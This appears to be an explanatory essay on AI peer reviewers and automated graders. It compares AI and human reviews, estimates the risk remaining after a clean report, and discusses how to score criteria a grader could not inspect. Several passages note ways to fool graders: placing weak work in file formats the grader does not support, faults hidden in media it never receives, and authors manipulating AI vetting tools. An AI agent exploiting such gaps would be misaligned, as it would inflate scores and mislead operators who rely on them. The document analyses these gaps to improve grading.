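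The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the text, figures and tables, the same instructions as the human reviewers, and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a purpose-built prompt and searched the web about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. Both preferred the AI reviews, which scored much higher on every criterion. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. Because AI judges can favor AI writing, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check for this bias.

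The human reviewers' one advantage was that they could consult supplementary files. Claude had none of these files in the matched condition, and the tuned condition added only web search and a better prompt. Evidently, a review written without the files can still be judged better than an expert's. The files may still be useful, since the experts may not have opened them.

### A good review may not have checked the data

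Part of the reason is how judges compare reviews. For one measure, King and Worthington had GPT-5.5 rank the two reviews without seeing the manuscript. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscript, which is a good way to catch a reviewer who has misread it. But if a table in the manuscript is wrong, a reviewer who repeats its numbers will pass that check.

Suppose two people review the earlier report on course reminders. One writes three pages of fair comments on the theory, the sample size and other possible explanations. The other opens the data, finds 1,244 people instead of the reported 1,204, and writes a paragraph about the missing 40. Only the short review could overturn the conclusion. But a judge who has only the manuscript can't confirm that those 40 people exist, and may well prefer the longer review for its breadth and useful suggestions.

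The rate of incorrect claims has a similar limitation because it measures precision, not detection. A reviewer who makes ten safe comments about wording has an incorrect-claim rate of zero.

### Why do other comparisons disagree?

Two other 2026 studies of journal articles reached different conclusions. In one, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

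*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected. The AI reviews came from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode. All the reviews were put into the same format, and two editors scored them without knowing who or what had written them. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. By the study's count, AI led on five of seven criteria, including the precision of the criticism.

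The AI reviews correctly predicted the journal's decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers, excluding ties. The human reviewers had an advantage, since the editor presumably read their reviews before deciding. The decision is also a weak test of whether a paper is right, because all the rejected manuscripts were later published.

The age of the models explains some of the conflict. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, and human reviewers did better on all four measures of quality. The models recommended rejecting 2% of the manuscripts, compared with 73% for the humans.

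The scoring may have contributed to that result. A review needed specific line numbers to score more than 1 out of 3 for detail, but the prompt asked the models only for major comments and a decision. Neither model gave a line number for any manuscript.

Older models don't always score below human reviewers. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues reported early results comparing human reviews of five BMJ submissions with reviews by five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comments on writing, organization, tables and figures, an editor gave the models an average of 3.7 out of 5 and the human reviewers 1.8. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that the instructions, the scoring and the choice of human reviewers matter as well as the model.

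A model that writes useful comments may still be a poor judge of whether to accept a paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 conference. The models had no target acceptance rate. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions.

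Human decisions are also an unreliable standard. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

### When AI reviewers can open the files

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by asking experts to judge each criticism separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The AI reviewers were agents with access to the supplementary files and code, though only 74% of the papers came with code.

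| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 raised important, well-supported points more often than the best human reviewer, but 13.8% of its criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 7.7% of the human's. King and Worthington found that the AI made fewer incorrect claims than human reviewers. They used a newer model and different human reviewers, and checked claims against the manuscript instead of relying on specialists' judgment. A specialist may know a criticism is wrong for reasons the manuscript doesn't mention.

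The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. This probably helped the AI reviewers in the last column, because it gave them reason to choose their strongest criticisms.

The scientists' comments describe both benefits and drawbacks of giving a reviewer many files. In 28 comments, they praised an AI reviewer for inspecting the code. For a physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the program and noticed that the text didn't make clear which of two versions of a calculation the authors had run. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The scientist who rated the review was impressed, and said that reading code takes too long and "I am not doing it on a regular basis".

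In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-pollution paper hadn't corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the agent summarizing what it has read when its context window fills up, which can leave out details it needs later.

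AI reviewers were also more alike than human reviewers. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a given human review, about the same as a second human (26%). But three AI reviewers together raised only 46%, because they often repeated each other. Replacing a human panel with AI would therefore lose many of the points people make.

### How often do human reviewers open code and data?

There is little evidence on how human reviewers use code, and most of it comes from computer science. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports the largest survey, from NeurIPS 2019. Of the 5,298 cases where reviewers said code was available, they said they looked at it in 2,255 (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). These are self-reports, and "looked at" could mean anything from running the program to glancing at a list of files.

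*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) reports a similar result for another 2019 conference, ICML, where 18.3% of the reviewers surveyed had looked at code and found it useful.

More recent figures are lower but come from a very small sample. *Position* describes 74 submissions that its authors handled at computer-vision conferences between 2024 and 2026. Sixteen came with code. Only 2 of the 48 reviews of those papers mentioned the code, and those 2 only thanked the authors for the effort. Some reviewers may have opened the code without mentioning it. *Position* calls the count incomplete, and the sample covers only one field.

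Reviewers seem to do what the conference or journal requires. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), researchers in human-computer interaction said in interviews that they generally didn't ask authors for data or code, because the conferences didn't require sharing. *Enforcing public data archiving policies in academic publishing* (2018) describes ecology journals that required authors to archive data but had done little to make checking it part of peer review. The journals' editors chose reviewers for subject knowledge, not for skill with data or code.

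Requiring authors to share code helps somewhat. At *PLOS Computational Biology*, which requires this, most reviewers now check that the code is there and some try to run it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *How Does Mandated Code Sharing Change Peer Review?* (2023).

Some computer-algebra conferences told authors that reviewers would examine their software. *Guidelines for writing and reviewing software in computer algebra* (2025) reports that code was available for 67 of the 75 pieces of software in the submitted papers. Reviewers recorded whether each program installed within 15 minutes, ran, and produced results that looked correct. Software is often the main contribution in computer algebra, so reviewers in other fields may be less willing to do these checks.

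Time is an obstacle, but a limited check can be quick. For *Position*, five experienced reviewers tried scripts that recalculate a paper's scores from its saved results. A short script took them about 5 minutes and a longer one 45 to 60 minutes. Such scripts would catch a miscalculated or misreported score, but they wouldn't show that the saved results were genuine.

Ordinary peer reviewers are therefore a low standard for judging how well an AI system checks files. Specialists such as the American Economic Association's data checkers would be a better standard, but none of these comparisons of AI and human reviews included them.

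## What does it mean when a grader finds nothing wrong?

When a grader reports no faults, the work may be sound, the grader may have missed a fault, or it may never have opened the file containing one. How reassuring a clean report is depends mainly on how often the grader finds the kind of fault in question when it exists. At the best detection rate in the original *SCICOQA* tests, a clean report lowers a 30% chance of a fault to about 19%. If the grader never saw the evidence, the chance stays at 30%.

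### How much risk remains?

Suppose 1,000 papers come with code, and in 300 of them the code contradicts the paper. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found 46.7% of known discrepancies. At that rate, a grader would flag 140 of the 300 faulty papers and pass the other 160. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 700 sound papers, it would pass the remaining 665. Of the 825 papers it passed, 160, or 19.4%, would be faulty.

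The same calculation works for any rates. If p is the chance of a fault before grading, r the detection rate and f the chance that the grader flags sound work, then

chance of a fault after a clean report = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line is the share of submissions that are faulty but pass, and the bottom line is the share that pass for any reason. The table shows the remaining risk for three values of p.

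| Grader | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file (r = 0, f = 0) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| r = 0.467, f = 0.05 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 45.7% |
| r = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 13.6% |

In the first row f is zero as well, because a grader has no basis for flagging a file it hasn't opened.

False alarms also affect the result. If the grader flagged half of the sound papers instead of 5%, the risk after a clean report would be 31%, slightly higher than before grading. A clean report lowers the risk only if the grader flags faulty papers more often than sound ones (r > f).

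### What the formula simplifies

The 30% is an assumption, since nobody knows how common most faults are. Litvak suggests estimating their frequency from the graders' findings. If a grader catches only 10% of one type of error, the true number is about ten times what it finds. He points out that this method fails for errors no system can catch.

The detection rate also varies by type of error. In the astrophysics test by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Code with the detailed prompt found 91.1% of numerical errors and 26.7% of citation errors. If p is 30% and f is 5% for both types, a paper with a clean report still has a 4% chance of containing a numerical error and a 25% chance of containing a citation error. The researchers list false confidence from this uneven detection among the risks of using these tools at scale.

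A grader can also raise few false alarms because it checks very little. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share of false flags on the machine-learning papers, at 3.5%. It found only 11.1% of the planted errors, and none of those in citations. (The 3.5% is a share of flags, so it can't be used as f.)

The formula also assumes that a paper has one fault or none. If each faulty paper had three, and the grader had an independent 46.7% chance of finding each, it would miss all three only 15% of the time. A paper with a completely clean report would then have about a 6% chance of being faulty. But such reports are probably rare, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an average of 3.8 discrepancies per paper in *SCICOQA*. The formula is more useful when applied to one claim at a time, because a grader that criticizes a footnote may still have missed a fault in the main result.

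If two graders missed faults independently, a second clean report would lower the risk from 19% to 12%. The reduction is smaller when graders tend to miss the same faults, as they did in Litvak's comparison of 11 systems. All 11 missed 7 of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 cases. All seven errors were deletions, so several clean reports are still weak evidence that nothing is missing from a paper.

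Authors may also try to manipulate a grader, which can work, according to *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026).

### How should a grader score what it couldn't inspect?

Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria. A submission fully meets three, but the grader can't open the file it needs to check the fourth. The score depends on how the operator handles the unchecked criterion, and each option gives authors a different incentive.

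| Treatment | Score | Incentive for authors |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as zero | 75% | Supply every file in a format the grader can open |
| Leave it out of the average | 100% | Put weak work where the grader can't see it |
| Judge from whatever evidence is available | 75%, or up to 100% if the grader accepts a description of the file | Describe the file well |
| Mark it "not assessed" and give a range | 75–100% | Little, unless approval depends on the missing part |
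| Pass it to a person | Undecided until someone checks | Prepare for an inspection, if inspections really happen |

In DuMateBench, Niu and colleagues give zero for a missing file and for any criterion the grader marks "cannot assess". This stops incomplete evidence from raising a score. However, they leave file types the grader doesn't support out of the average. Suppose a report deserves 0.9 and an accompanying video deserves 0.3. The average is 0.6 if the grader supports video and 0.9 if it doesn't, so an author who can choose the format could get a higher score by putting weaker work in a format the grader doesn't support.

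In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate office tasks for training AI agents. They tell their grader to judge only from the evidence supplied and not to guess what is in missing audio or video. A criterion that depends on the missing material earns no credit. But some criteria deduct points for a fault, and for those, no credit means no deduction. An agent would apparently escape the penalty for a fault in a video that the grader never received.

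Zhu and colleagues use another model call to attribute each lost point to the agent, the rubric or the task itself. In the first versions of the tasks, an average of 1.66 of the roughly 42 criteria per task failed because of the rubric and 0.92 because of the task. No label covers points lost because the grader couldn't see the evidence, so these could be wrongly attributed to the agent.

When the grader breaks down, it makes more sense to leave the criterion out of the score. *SaaSBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, does this if the grading model is unavailable or returns an unreadable answer. Neither is the agent's fault, but leaving out a criterion it would have failed raises its score.

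Scoring every abstention as zero can also penalize good work. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev Choice abstained from rating how well a chatbot recovered from errors in 17 conversations. The dataset's labels were "Yes" for 14 of them and "Somewhat" for the other three. Some of the conversations may have contained no errors, in which case "not applicable" would have been the right answer.

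*AgentStripes* distinguishes between safeguards that are absent, unassessed and not applicable. If an unassessed safeguard could change an agent's level, the agent gets a range of levels instead of a single one. This happened for 12 of the 30 agents in the study, each time because the graders had not received material that was in the agent's files. In three cases, the missing material was in a README that the software had cut short.

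The headline result is the lower end of the range, so nine agents appear at the bottom level even though the graders never found a basic requirement unmet. Ignoring the unassessed safeguards would have changed 11 of the 30 headline levels. A planned revision will separate "not shown" to the graders from "not found" in the release, and count only the second against the agent. The same distinction would be fair in ordinary grading, since an author is responsible for submitting every file, but the operator is responsible if the grader never opens one that was submitted.

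A person can settle what the grader couldn't check, but only by opening the file, which many peer reviewers don't do. Human review may also take a lot of time and change few verdicts. When Zubeldia and colleagues' panel of models was unsure whether a review had caught an error, another model call decided using the full PDF. This happened for about 35% of the decisions, and the second verdict matched the first in 92% of those cases. If human checks change verdicts as rarely, an operator should save them for cases where a different verdict would change the outcome.

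### Why a genuine quotation isn't enough

Operators can make it harder for a grader to invent support by requiring evidence for each verdict. In *AgentStripes*, a grader rating a safeguard has to quote the files it relies on. A program accepts a quotation only if it finds the text in the cited file within three lines of the stated position. The program discards any rating above zero that has neither an accepted quotation nor support from the study's automated code checks. A safeguard counts as unassessed unless it has accepted ratings from at least two of three graders.

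The program found 4,432 of 4,479 quotations, or 99.0%, in the cited files. The graders therefore rarely made up text, but the study didn't measure whether the quotations supported their ratings.

Suppose a grader gives an agent a high rating for human oversight and quotes its README: "A person approves every refund." A settings file turns approval off by default, so the rating is wrong, but the quotation is genuine and passes the check.

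One remedy is to record what kind of evidence supports each rating. *AgentStripes* gives documentation 50% of full credit, most code 70%, and a test run by the assessor 100%. Of the 22 agents that met its basic requirements, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one of those requirements. Twelve of the 30 levels would have changed if nearly all the requirements that can limit a level had needed evidence from code.

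Operators can also decide what evidence they will accept before grading starts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), a paper on essay grading, assigns each checklist item a type of evidence and a rule for using it, and keeps both fixed during scoring. A rule could require a recalculation for the earlier criterion that a forecast's total must update when the growth rate changes. Quoting the displayed total accurately would then not count as evidence.

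Quotations are even less useful for a clean verdict, because a grader can quote a wrong formula, but no quotation shows that a workbook has no wrong formulas. To judge a clean verdict, a reader needs to know what the grader checked. "No faults found" is much less informative than "traced all 52 formulas on the Forecast sheet and found no faults; did not open the Assumptions sheet". This information should come from the log of tool calls, not from the grader's account.

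### Which checks are worth making?

Few operators can check everything. A check is worth making if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × r × L > c

Here L is the loss from an undetected fault, c is the resources the check uses, including time spent on false alarms, and r is the chance that this check finds a fault that earlier checks missed.

Suppose a total has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would find 80% of such errors, and a wrong total would cost the company $20,000. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800, which easily justifies an hour of an accountant's time. For a footnote with the same odds, where a mistake would cost $50, a check is worth $2, so only an automated one would be worthwhile.

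The average cost of finding an error can be a misleading guide to whether another check is worthwhile. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning cost about 4 cents per error found. The commercial service Refine.ink cost $8.77 per error, yet it was the most useful addition to the best single model. But for an operator who had already run all the general-purpose models, the two commercial services together found only two more errors. Refine.ink's reviews of the ten papers cost about $500, so each extra error cost at least $250. That would still be worth paying if one of them reversed a paper's conclusion.

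Importance alone is a poor guide to what to check. When models picked a paper's most central figures, they usually left out the flawed one. An operator also has to consider which parts are likely to be wrong, such as a hand-copied table or a dataset that shrank between collection and analysis.

Some checks should be random, because authors who can predict which files a grader will open have less reason to be careful with the rest. *AgentStripes* specifies that when developers submit their own test runs as evidence, the assessor repeats a random sample where possible. But a small sample can easily miss rare faults. If 5 of 100 data files are faulty, a grader who opens 10 at random has only a 42% chance of opening a faulty one.

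Random checks over many submissions also provide an estimate of p. Suppose people check 50 randomly chosen submissions and confirm faults in 10. If such checks find 80% of faulty submissions, the true share of submissions with faults is probably about 25%, and an operator can use that in the formula instead of a guess.
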